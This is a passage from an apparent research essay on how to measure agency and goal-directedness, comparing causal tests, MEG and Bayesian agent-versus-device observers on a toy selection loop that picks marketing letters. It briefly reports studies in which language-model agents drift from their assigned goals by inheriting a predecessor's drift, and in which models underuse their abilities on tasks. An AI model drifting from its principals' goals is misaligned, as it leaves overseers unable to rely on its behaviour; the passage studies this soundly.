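A loop does not need to be good at getting replies to pass, and being good at it is not enough. A rival company's program might write only alarming letters and test none of them. As long as alarming letters work, all its mailings are of the better kind, compared with three quarters at N = 2. But it is in the same position as the rock, because it will carry on as before when taste reverses. Testing 1,000 of its drafts would not help, since the selector would have no plain letter to choose.

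If customers change their minds after the trials but before the main mailing, even a company with N = 1,000 will send the wrong letter. Like moving the cheese in the middle of a round, this does not count against the loop.

### A selector that seldom acts

Selection can be even weaker than N = 2. Suppose the company compares two drafts and keeps the winner in only a fraction e of its campaigns, and otherwise sends a draft at random. A defender of degrees can use the same mixture to fill the gap between one draft and two. The share of alarming mailings is 1/2 + e/4 while alarming letters draw the replies and 1/2 − e/4 after taste reverses, a shift of e/2.

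The loop passes the test whenever e is above zero, because the shift is then also above zero, and fails only when e is exactly zero. By this test, a company that made a real comparison in one campaign out of a million, and tossed a coin in the rest, would be running an agent.

Noisy trials have the same effect as a selector that seldom acts. If the groups of test customers are so small that the better of two different drafts wins only 55% of the time, the mailings shift as much as with perfect trials and e = 0.1. Real trials always contain some noise, so small values of e are probably common.

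Detecting a small shift takes many campaigns. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a real shift and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm needs about 16/e² campaigns before the reversal and as many after it, according to a standard calculation for small e.

| e | Alarming mailings before | Alarming mailings after | Campaigns needed before and again after (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 12 |
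| 0.5 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 59 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 1,600 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 49.75% | 157,000 |

At one campaign a week, the experiment in the last row would take about 6,000 years. A tester who could run 1,000 campaigns on each side of the reversal would usually find no adaptation when e was much below 0.13, and might report that the loop becomes an agent at around that point. A tester who could run 100,000 would put the point at about 0.013. These figures would reflect the sizes of the experiments rather than a threshold in the loop. Kenton and colleagues note that measuring a mechanism with complete precision would take infinitely many rounds. A finite experiment on behaviour therefore can't show that e is zero, only that any adaptation is smaller than a certain size, although someone who can read the company's code may be able to tell at once whether e is zero.

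### Selecting with a fixed scoring model

The company that relies on a fixed scoring model keeps sending alarming letters after taste reverses, so its shift is zero even at N = 1,000. By the divergence measure, this company selects about five times as strongly as the one that runs trials on two drafts (0.69 nats against 0.13), yet it fails the causal test and the other passes. The test detects whether information about the effects of letters influences the choice of letter, not how strongly the company selects.

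The loop with a fixed scoring model is an agent with respect to predicted scores, though not with respect to replies. Suppose the causal model includes the predicted score in place of the replies, and an engineer swaps the scoring program for one that gives plain letters higher scores. The mailings then change at once.

Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar arrangement, actor-critic learning, in which a critic predicts how much reward each possible action will bring and an actor chooses the action the critic rates highest. Their procedure identifies both as agents. The critic's utility is the accuracy of its predictions, and the actor's utility is the critic's rating. If the world changes while the critic's ratings stay the same, the actor's behaviour does not change. A company with a fixed scoring model is like an actor whose critic has stopped learning.

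If the company retrains its scoring model on recent replies, a change in taste affects the letters indirectly. Kenton and colleagues discuss this effect in recommender systems. An earlier proposal was to have a recommender maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the model comes from. If developers fit it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations alters the predicted clicks, which in turn alter what the system recommends. The system is then adapting to its own influence on people. Likewise, a fixed scoring model keeps a loop from pursuing replies only until somebody refits the model to replies.

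Retraining makes it possible for the scorer and the picker together to pursue something that neither pursues alone. Kenton and colleagues suggested that one could describe an actor and its critic, at a coarser level, as a single agent that seeks the real reward, but they did not prove it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves it for a one-step case. The paper counts a simple model as a faithful representation of a detailed one if, roughly, interventions on the detailed model lead to the same results as the corresponding interventions on the simple one. The single-agent model meets this standard, and within it the action is the best possible response to the reward itself.

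### What goes into the model

The two-variable model of the letter company could be made more detailed, with a separate variable for each draft, each trial's reply count, the letter that goes out and the replies to it. In this model, the mechanism of the outgoing letter is the rule "keep the draft with the top count". When taste reverses, the counts and the letter change, but the rule does not. No mechanism responds to any other, so the procedure finds no terminal edges and no agent, even though the company, its customers and its mailings are the same as before.

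Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether something is a decision or a utility depends on the frame, as Mr Jones's agency did in the sprinkler example. In their illustration, a designer draws a blueprint, a factory uses it to make a thermometer, and the thermometer reads correctly or not. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and the correct reading is its utility. If a modeller leaves out only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out only the reading, the blueprint is a decision that aims at a certain kind of thermometer.

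In an appendix they also show how to reduce a detailed model to a compact one, using the example of a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the rewards. In a diagram of two rounds, the policy in the second round depends on what the program chose and received in the first. They remove the first round's choice and reward, which leaves a direct link from the reward mechanism to the later policy. Then they merge the two rounds, so that an intervention on the reward mechanism changes it in both. The policy now responds to the reward mechanism, and the procedure finds a decision and a utility. If the company's trials are treated as the first round and the main mailing as the second, the same steps lead to the two-variable model in which the loop is an agent at N = 2.

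The merging matters because it treats test customers and mailing customers as one population whose taste changes all at once. A modeller could instead count the trials as part of the sender's internal workings. In that model, if only the taste of the main mailing's recipients changed, the letters would stay the same. Jørgensen and colleagues have a theorem that fits this second model. It applies to a high-level variable made up of low-level parts whose mechanisms are all fixed. If the translation between levels is faithful and loses no information about the variable's direct causes, the variable can be an agent only in a trivial sense.

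Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the problem goes beyond causal diagrams. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Deciding whether a system meets any of these conditions requires a prior commitment, and they call the set of commitments a reference frame. For the source of action, the commitment is the choice of causal variables, and here they cite the causal test. For adaptation, it is the choice of which changes count. A fixed policy that maps each input to an action is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if only a change in the mapping counts. "Keep the draft with the top count" is a policy of this type. The same choice determines whether the language model that has just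 read about the customers' new taste has adapted.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and that attempts to do so only show how well a formal model fits a system. One reason they give is that goals can always be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Similarly, the goal of the letter company's loop might be replies, replies within the trial period, or replies from the sort of customer who ends up in trials.

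I don't think this is a strong argument against selection loops in particular, because the mouse can stop counting as an agent in the same way. If we draw each of its earlier trips as a variable and add a learning rule such as "repeat whatever led to cheese", that rule never changes either. The same would be true of any learner that follows a fixed learning rule, and perhaps of people too.

Frames also differ in how useful they are for a given purpose. Both models of the letter company predict the same mailings after taste reverses. The compact one is easier to use and requires no knowledge of the company's internal workings, while the detailed one lets an engineer see which part to remove. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they mention predictive or explanatory power, in the spirit of Dennett, as one possible principle.

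Agency depends on the choice of model much as speed depends on a frame of reference, and speed is still useful enough to regulate. But physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, while the theory of agency has only the beginnings of such rules, in work like that of Jørgensen and colleagues. This dependence is a problem for a threshold account. The line between N = 1 and N = 2 is sharp within the compact model, but other models may have no such line.

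### What the correctness theorem covers

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the true agents, decisions and utilities under five assumptions. One is that every agent responds to any mechanism intervention in the way that maximizes its expected utility. The letter loop doesn't do this at any finite N, because there is always some chance that the batch contains no good draft. MacDermott and colleagues set the same condition, saying that refined versions of these criteria are necessary and sufficient if the agents are "ideal game-theoretic players".

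So the loop meets the two conditions for a terminal edge, but the theorem does not guarantee that the resulting verdict is correct. *Discovering Agents* also lists weaker conditions under which the procedure identifies every decision but may also produce false positives. These conditions are little help here, because the dispute is over whether a loop with two drafts is a false positive.

Jørgensen and colleagues offer a way around the assumption by defining an agent relative to a "rationality relation", which specifies the policies that a given kind of agent could adopt in each situation. They mainly use best response but allow other relations. One such relation could be "take the best of N draws", which the letter loop would satisfy exactly.

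Such freedom risks making everything an agent. They point out that even under best response, any variable counts as an agent with a constant utility function, because every policy is then equally good. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two situations. The letter loop is at most a trivial agent at N = 1, where it behaves the same way whatever customers like, but it is a non-trivial one at N = 2. This puts the line in the same place as before, without assuming that the loop always finds the best letter.

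### Gradients and partitions

Kenton and his colleagues announced their paper in a forum post, also called *Discovering Agents*, and two of the main criticisms appear in the comments. Roman Leventov objected that agency is more of a gradient than a yes-or-no property. He also thought "agent" was too loaded a word for what the paper defines, and suggested "consequentialist" instead. When MacDermott and colleagues introduce MEG, their graded measure of goal-directedness, they similarly complain that the causal test gives only a binary answer.

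The test classifies a loop with e = 1 and the weak selector, with e = 0.000001, the same way, though the first switches its mailings when customers change and the second would need millions of campaigns to show any difference. However, the test already contains a graded quantity, the size of the shift, which a defender of degrees can use. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, later co-wrote *Agency from a causal perspective*, which accepts that adaptation comes in degrees and proposes measuring how quickly and how effectively a system adapts. A loop with ten drafts adapts more effectively than a loop with two.

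Jørgensen and colleagues quantified a related idea by simulating five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. Their baseline was a prediction that nothing would change. When countries used a voting system that charges people for the effect of their votes on others, the single-agent model cut the error by 95.0%. When they used the median vote, it cut the error by 88.6%. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the model did 9.3% worse than the baseline. This approach replaces the question of whether a country is an agent with the question of how well treating it as one predicts its response to change, which can range from very well to not at all.

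The other criticism concerns the division into object-level variables and mechanisms. One commenter on the *Discovering Agents* post wrote that the idea works well once somebody has divided up the variables, but that physical systems do not come already divided. It is unclear, for example, whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Leventov added that people can change their policy in response to a single event, so one cannot assume that mechanisms stay fixed during a round. The letter company illustrates this objection, because a single campaign contains both the trials and the mailing that depends on them.

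Everitt agreed that the formalism relies on the division, and replied that repetition often supplies it, as in the appendix on the bandit algorithm. For a company that runs a campaign every month this seems right, since letters and replies vary from one campaign to the next while taste and the company's habits persist. For a company that runs only one campaign, somebody has to decide to treat the trials as earlier rounds. As for the reflex, Everitt answered that it would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, much as a thermostat inherits agency from its designers. (He hoped to find a separate account of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves.)

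He also expected that making a model coarser might change how many agents it contains but not whether it contains any, though he said he had no results on this. The letter example looks like an exception, since the trial-by-trial model contains no agent and the two-variable model contains one.

The commenter who raised the reflex concluded that the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than how to identify them. Another sceptic asked how much computation such diagrams would take. Everitt replied that the work's main value is conceptual, because it helps to know what experiment would settle the question even if nobody can run it. With a selection loop, somebody often can run the experiment. A company could run a copy of its system on simulated customers, reverse the customers' taste and compare the mailings. With two drafts and noise-free trials, a few dozen campaigns would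 be enough.

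## Goal-directedness as a measured quantity

The causal test gives only a yes or no answer, but MacDermott and colleagues proposed a numerical measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which formalises Dennett's intentional stance. MEG is high when assuming that a system is optimising some goal predicts its behaviour much better than chance, and zero when the assumption doesn't improve the prediction.

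### From a goal to a prediction

A goal alone doesn't predict what a system will do, because the system may be bad at pursuing it. MEG therefore covers every level of success, from the worst possible to the best. For each level, it uses the most random behaviour that achieves exactly that much success, which assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. For a single choice, the probability of an option is then proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). With β = 0 the system picks at random, with a large positive β it nearly always picks the best option, and with a negative β it tends to pick bad ones.

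The observer then finds the β that fits the actual behaviour best and compares its predictions with blind guessing:

MEG = average of [log(predicted probability of what the system did) − log(1/number of options)]

For a system that makes several choices in a row, the terms add up.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can smell whether cheese is to its left or right, with both equally likely, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting prediction gives the mouse a 0.8 probability of going to the cheese, for an average log probability of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Blind guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get the maximum, 0.69. The first mouse gets the cheese four times out of five but only 28% of the maximum score, because a goal that fails to predict one move in five leaves a lot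 of uncertainty.

Counting each piece of cheese twice doesn't change the score, because β halves. A system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. The maximum score rises with the number of options and the number of choices, which makes sense under MacDermott and colleagues' interpretation of MEG as the amount of evidence that behaviour gives for a goal-directed policy over a random one.

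They also prove that if a system's choices affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. For example, if letters affect a company's sales only through replies, its loop is at least as goal-directed towards replies as towards sales. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal without following a letter's effects indefinitely.

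### Random moves and easy goals

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. A simulated agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right. The squares between those corners are a cliff, and at each step there is a 30% chance that wind pushes the agent an extra square up, towards the cliff. The agent gains 10 points on the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 on any other square.

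The first experiment made the agent's policy steadily more random by raising ε, the rate of random moves. MEG with respect to the game's own points fell from 2.4 at ε = 0.1 to 0.20 at ε = 0.5, and was below 0.01 from ε = 0.7 onwards. The experiment also measured MEG without assuming a goal, by having a small neural network search for the scoring of squares that best predicted the moves. This second measure fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to about 0.1.

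An optimal policy in the second experiment scored 37.8, so even a few random moves seem to remove most of the score. This is probably because MEG models a goal-directed system as making minor mistakes more often than serious ones, whereas random moves are as likely to lead off a cliff as into a harmless detour.

The second experiment used optimal policies and made the goal easier, by extending it from one square to as many as four.

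| Squares in the goal | MEG for the actual goal | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The middle column mostly falls because success at an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying. Suppose a company can send four kinds of letter and always sends the same one. If only that kind draws replies, its MEG is log 4, or 1.39. If three of the four draw replies equally well, a random choice would usually have done as well, and MEG drops to log(4/3), or 0.29. A search for the best-fitting goal would bring it back to 1.39 by proposing that the company wants the effects of that particular letter. In CliffWorld, similarly, the policies headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained them better than the real one did. (The search can miss the best goal, which is presumably why its figure for a single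 square is below 37.8.)

Such a search needs limits because, as Abel and colleagues point out, one can describe any system with outputs as having some goal, even a rock, whose goal might be to convince all observers that it is a rock. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer define goals over the results of actions but not the actions themselves. Otherwise every deterministic policy would get the top score. For the same reason, they say, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

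### The letter loop's score

The figures for letters come from applying MacDermott and colleagues' definition to the example, since they do not discuss selection loops. The decision is which kind of letter to send everyone, and the goal is replies. With only two options, some value of β matches any share of alarming mailings exactly, and MEG is log 2 minus the entropy of the mailings.

When the generator is even, a blind guess has the same odds as the generator. MEG then equals the KL divergence between what the loop mails and what the generator drafts. This is 0.13 at N = 2 and levels off at 0.69 as N grows. By this measure, a loop with two drafts is somewhat less goal-directed than the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time. The score rises smoothly, as a continuum account would predict.

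If the program writes alarming letters only 10% of the time, the share of alarming mailings is 1 − 0.9^N.

| N | Alarming mailings | MEG | Signed MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| 7 | 52% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 22 | 90% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 44 | 99% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A company that sends its only draft gets the same MEG as one that selects from 22, while a company that selects from seven gets almost none, because MEG also counts behaviour that works against a goal as goal-directed. At N = 1, nine out of ten mailings are of the kind that draws fewer replies, so a negative β predicts them well, as if the company were avoiding replies. At N = 7, selection almost exactly cancels the generator's bias, so the two kinds of mailing are about equally likely.

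MacDermott and colleagues mention this property in a footnote. They defend it on the grounds that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance on some goal is an accident, and very bad performance may not be an accident either. For readers who disagree, they offer a signed variant, which is negative whenever the system does worse than random choice. The signed score in the last column rises steadily with N.

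But the measure still ascribes an aversion to replies to a company whose program simply tends to write plainly. One could fix this by comparing the loop with its own generator instead of with a blind guess. The predictions would start from the generator's usual frequencies and tilt towards replies. With two kinds of letter, the score would again be the KL divergence from the generator, which is 0 at N = 1, 0.56 at N = 7 and 1.76 at N = 22. This version measures what selection adds, which is narrower than the goal-directedness of the whole loop.

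Blind guessing is also an unreliable baseline because it depends on how one counts the options. Suppose the even generator's plain letters all have the same text, while its alarming ones come in nine equally common and equally effective wordings. If the options are the ten texts, a blind guess is alarming 90% of the time. The loop with two drafts sends alarming letters 75% of the time, so its signed MEG is now −0.09, even though the company's behavior hasn't changed. MacDermott and colleagues warn that choosing a coarse or fine-grained variable can affect MEG, and here the choice changes its sign.

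### Opposite rankings

MEG and the causal test can rank two systems in opposite orders. The rival company whose frozen program writes only alarming letters fails the causal test. But as long as customers respond to alarm, assuming that the company wants replies predicts its mailings perfectly, so it gets the top MEG of 0.69. The loop with two drafts passes the causal test but has a MEG of 0.13.

MEG and the causal test give different results because MEG as defined uses only conditions that actually occur, while the causal test depends on what would happen in others. MacDermott and colleagues call this restriction MEG's primary drawback and suggest also computing MEG under interventions, which they leave to future work. The letter example is simple enough to try this. Suppose customers prefer alarming letters in half of all campaigns and plain ones in the other half, and their taste stays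 fixed within each campaign.

| System | Causal test (for replies) | MEG, steady taste | MEG, changing taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drafts, real trials | Passes | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Eight drafts, real trials | Passes | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two drafts, compared in one campaign out of ten | Passes | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Frozen program, always alarming | Fails | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1,000 drafts, fixed scoring model | Fails | 0.69 | 0 |

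The last two systems now send the preferred letter only half the time, so knowing what customers like doesn't help predict which letter these systems will send. The mouse example already contained this sort of variation, since the cheese could be on either side, so a mouse that always ran right would have scored zero.

With changing taste, every system in the table that fails the causal test scores zero, and the others score higher the more strongly they respond. A company that compares two drafts in a small fraction e of its campaigns scores about e²/8, which is about one ten-trillionth of a nat if it does so in one campaign in a million. The causal experiment takes so long for weak selectors because it needs about 2/MEG campaigns on each side of the reversal. In this example, a defender of thresholds and a defender of degrees could therefore agree on all the measurements but disagree about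 whether scoring above zero matters more than how far above zero a system scores.

The agreement depends on how often taste changes, and someone has to decide which mixture of conditions to use. If taste reversed in only one campaign out of 100, the frozen program would still score at least 0.64.

A system can also score zero for reasons that have nothing to do with its aims. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where searching for cheese looks the same as wandering about. They consider it a defect that MEG treats all behaviour in this grid alike. Even a system that tried very hard to get replies would score zero if customers answered every letter equally often. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

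Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MEG treats an agent's surroundings as if they made no decisions, and this objection is harder to answer. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. The letter company would have this problem if repeatedly sending alarming letters made its customers tire of them.

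### Even evidence, sudden verdicts

A measure can change smoothly even when the judgment people base on it changes abruptly. In *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), an observer can describe a system as a "device", which is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or as an "agent", which has a goal and usually takes the best action for it, with some rate of mistakes. The observer starts with equal confidence in the two descriptions, calculates how probable each makes the observed behaviour, and updates by Bayes' rule.

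The test used a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons, which were its possible goals. The possible devices reacted only to the square in front of them and their own last move, which still allows about 10^14 different rules. When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, the observer favoured "device" by more than 100 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the observer favoured "agent" by about 940 to one. The odds for "agent" rose to nearly 100,000 to one when the triangle took a clumsy 66-step trip to a balloon 36 steps away, because a longer trip supplies more evidence and the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

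Whether the triangle counted as an agent also depended on which goals the observer could consider. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course for another. The observer called it an agent because they allowed for a change of goal, and would otherwise have called it a device.

A simplified version, which is not in the paper, shows why the verdict can flip quickly. An observer who knows that customers prefer alarming letters watches a letter company's mailings. The observer thinks there is a 1% chance that the company runs a selection loop with N drafts and a 99% chance that it tosses a coin. If the company does run the loop, each campaign adds evidence for this equal, on average, to the loop's MEG. The observer starts at odds of 99 to 1 against the loop, so reaching even odds takes log 99, or about 4.6 nats, of evidence.

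| N | Average evidence per campaign (nats) | Campaigns to reach even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 35 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 7 |

Evidence accumulates evenly across campaigns, but the observer's confidence rises unevenly. With N = 8, average evidence takes the observer from 1% to 10% in about four campaigns, and from 10% to 90% in the next seven. The change is sharper when the number of campaigns is fixed and N varies. After 20 campaigns with average evidence, the observer's confidence that there is a loop is 12% if N = 2, 85% if N = 3 and 99% if N = 4. The apparent threshold at three drafts depends on the observer's starting opinion and on how many campaigns they watch. After 100 campaigns they would be almost certain of a loop even at N = 2, and after five they would doubt there was one, whatever the value of N.

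A fair coin, as used in this version, is an easy alternative for the loop to beat. Orseau and colleagues let devices have any bias. If taste never changes, their formulas for a two-way choice with no other inputs give every possible sequence of letters the same probability under "a device that sends alarming letters 75% of the time" as under "an agent that seeks replies and succeeds 75% of the time", so the observer stays at 50% forever. If taste changes from campaign to campaign and devices can't sense it, a device can do no better than a fair coin, and the loop again gains about 0.13 nats per campaign at N = 2. As with MEG, the observer needs to see the system in changing conditions to distinguish the two descriptions.

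Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use a similar ratio. They compare how likely a policy is to result from picking a random reward function and finding a near-optimal policy for it with how likely it is to result from picking a policy at random. Exact probabilities are hard to compute, so they train a classifier to tell the two sources apart. In simulated worlds with ten states, the most useful feature was whether a policy stayed where it was, which random policies did more often. The ratio is uninformative for the letter company. With two letters and no randomness, the possible policies are "always plain" and "always alarming", and each is equally likely to come from either source.

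### Ability and effort

All these measures reward success, so they can mistake a lack of ability for a lack of trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities for a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

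A score of 1 means that the model did as well as it could, even if that wasn't very well. A score of 0 means that it did no better than chance.

They gave language models tasks with three to five simulated blocks:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks, with noisy readings, and build the tallest tower of two blocks |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height |
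| Plan and execute | Do the same and also build the towers, despite distractions and actions that go wrong |
| Combined | Measure, plan and build |

To find out what a model could do, the researchers tested each component of a task separately, such as estimating the height of one block. They then simulated how well a model with those abilities would do on the whole task if it used them fully. In March and April 2025, they ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks.

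Most models did not use their full abilities, especially when they had to gather information. They took more measurements when estimating a height was the whole task than when it was the first step of a larger one. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

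The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score captures a fairly stable trait. The ranking also broadly matched how persistently the models rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. Everitt and colleagues tested whether long conversations caused the gap by taking models through the components one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length was not the full explanation.

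The method assumes that the components of a task need less motivation than the whole task. It also counts only effort towards the goal in the prompt, and a model trained to be brief may stop measuring because it is pursuing brevity too. The models tested are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses.

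By this definition, a letter loop that always sends the best draft in its batch is fully goal-directed at N = 2, and no more so at N = 1,000, because extra drafts increase an ability it already uses in full. The company that compares its two drafts in only a fraction e of its campaigns scores e. But the score depends on what counts as an ability. If a company could easily test 1,000 drafts but tests two, it achieves only half of the possible improvement over random mailings, and one could score it at 0.5. A continuum account therefore needs either a scale on which N matters a great deal or one on which it may not matter at all.

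### Newer measurements

Work from 2026 has mostly measured narrower things than overall goal-directedness. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to join the field, holds that agency comes in degrees. It suggests tracking a system's time horizon, the highest task difficulty at which the system still succeeds about half the time, until somebody defines goals and beliefs precisely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that sorts systems into levels, which then serve as thresholds for governance. The lowest level on the test's purpose scale is for purely reactive systems that do not represent a goal, and higher levels require increasingly stable goals. The letter loop would presumably stay at the lowest level no matter how many drafts it tested.

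Goal stability can depend heavily on what a system has just read. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put language models in charge of a fictional hedge fund with instructions to maximise profits. Recent models mostly kept to the goal under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from a weaker model that had drifted, they often continued its drift.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grids. It chose fewer optimal moves as the grids got larger and more maze-like, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards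 the key. An observer who saw only those moves might conclude that getting the key was the model's goal. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is not enough to establish what a model's goals are, and they also look for goals inside the model.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured whether models fail in a consistent direction. They divided a model's errors into bias, the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance, the tendency to make different ones. If a system competently pursues the wrong goal, its errors should be mostly bias. They sampled at least 30 answers to most questions from models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, and found that variance accounted for a larger share of error as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger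 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

Selection has the opposite effect in the letter example. Suppose the company would prefer plain letters, and alarming ones win only because it scores drafts on replies. If p is the share of mailings that are alarming and each counts as an error of size 1, the average squared error is p, of which p² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance. With N drafts, the share due to variance is 1 − p, or 1/2^N, which is 50% with one draft, 25% with two and 0.1% with ten. Each extra draft makes the company's errors more frequent and halves the share due to chance.

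## Properties of agency that more selection does and does not supply

Testing more drafts makes the letter company's mailings more effective and more predictable. Most accounts of agency also require other things, such as memory, beliefs or some part in setting one's own goals. Some accounts treat agency as a set of properties that a system can have to different degrees. Others require a minimum set of parts, without which a system is not an agent, however well it performs. The verdicts and arithmetic about letters do not come from these works, none of which discusses the letter company.

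### Eight dimensions

In their post on agency and causality, MacDermott and colleagues list eight dimensions of agency. Degrees of freedom are the options open to a system, and influence is how much its choices affect the world. Four dimensions concern adaptation: how fast a system adapts, how effectively it adapts, the range of environmental changes it can adapt to (robustness), and the range of new goals it can adapt to (retargetability). Coherence is how steadily a system pursues one goal, and self-preservation is its tendency to keep itself going.

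| Dimension | The letter loop | Effect of raising N |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | Two kinds of letter | None |
| Influence | Depends on the number of customers and how much tone matters to them | None, apart from the trials |
| Speed | Follows a change of taste in the next campaign | None, or slower if trials run one after another |
| Effectiveness | Sends the better letter with probability 1 − 1/2^N | Rises |
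| Robustness | Follows changes that show up in the trials | Rises if the generator has rare outputs |
| Retargetability | Maximises whatever count it receives | Present from N = 2 |
| Coherence | Favours replies in every campaign | Present from N = 2 |
| Self-preservation | None | Never appears |

When the program writes only two kinds of letter, effectiveness is the only one of the eight properties that clearly rises with N. Robustness also rises with N if the program writes more varied letters. Suppose customers come to prefer a humorous letter that the program writes once in 1,000 drafts. A company that tests 1,000 drafts will usually have a humorous one to try, but a company that tests two rarely will. The trials also have an influence of their own, since testing 1,000 drafts on 100 customers each puts experimental letters in front of 100,000 people.

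The post adds perception as an optional dimension, and perception also rises with N. The trials show which tone customers prefer only if the batch contains both tones, which happens with probability 1 − 1/2^(N−1). This probability equals the shift that the causal test measures, because taste can affect the mailing only when both tones are available.

Coherence is harder to judge. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring it by how similar a system's goal is from one decision to the next, and by that standard the loop is fully coherent. But they introduce the idea with governments that pursue infrastructure projects over decades, and the loop selects only for replies to the current campaign. Suppose a plain letter draws replies from 8% of customers and an alarming one from 10%, but all reply rates fall by three points in the month after an alarming mailing. The alarming letter still does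 better by two points in every trial. Selecting harder for this month's replies therefore lowers the long-run average reply rate, from 7.5% at N = 1 to 7.25% at N = 2 and 7% at N = 10. A company that sent only plain letters would get 8%.

MacDermott and colleagues leave open whether their dimensions are independent and suggest that influence, adaptation and coherence might together set an upper limit on overall goal-directedness. If so, raising N would increase goal-directedness only until another dimension limited it. In the letter example, that would happen early, because the loop almost always sends the better letter by N = 8.

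### Ways of adapting

The same post uses Dennett's distinction between four kinds of agent. Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning and Gregorian agents by learning from others. A species may evolve warmer fur over many generations, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat.

The letter loop most resembles the Darwinian kind. Its drafts vary by chance, and customers' replies determine which one survives. But nothing passes from one campaign's winner to the next campaign's drafts, so the loop lacks the inheritance that lets evolution accumulate changes. The company with a fixed scoring model looks more Popperian, since it rejects weak drafts before any customer receives them. But it adapts less well than the letter loop because its predictions stay the same when tastes change, and planning improves on trial and error only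 if the planner's model is up to date.

A loop can also contain a part that ranks above the loop itself. MacDermott and colleagues place language models at the Gregorian level because these models learn from people. If the drafting program is a language model, a Gregorian generator is part of a loop that works by trial and error, and raising N changes neither the generator's level nor the loop's.

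Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea tie the degree of agency to a system's internal hierarchy. The letter company has one selector above one generator, whether it tests two drafts or 1,000. It could add a level by splitting 1,000 drafts into ten groups of 100, picking the best of each group, and then picking the best of the ten winners. If the trials were noise-free, it would send the same letter as if it had picked the best of all 1,000 at once, so a measure that only counted levels would go up without any change in behaviour.

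### A floor of five elements

The five elements that *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* requires of every agent, at least in part, are:

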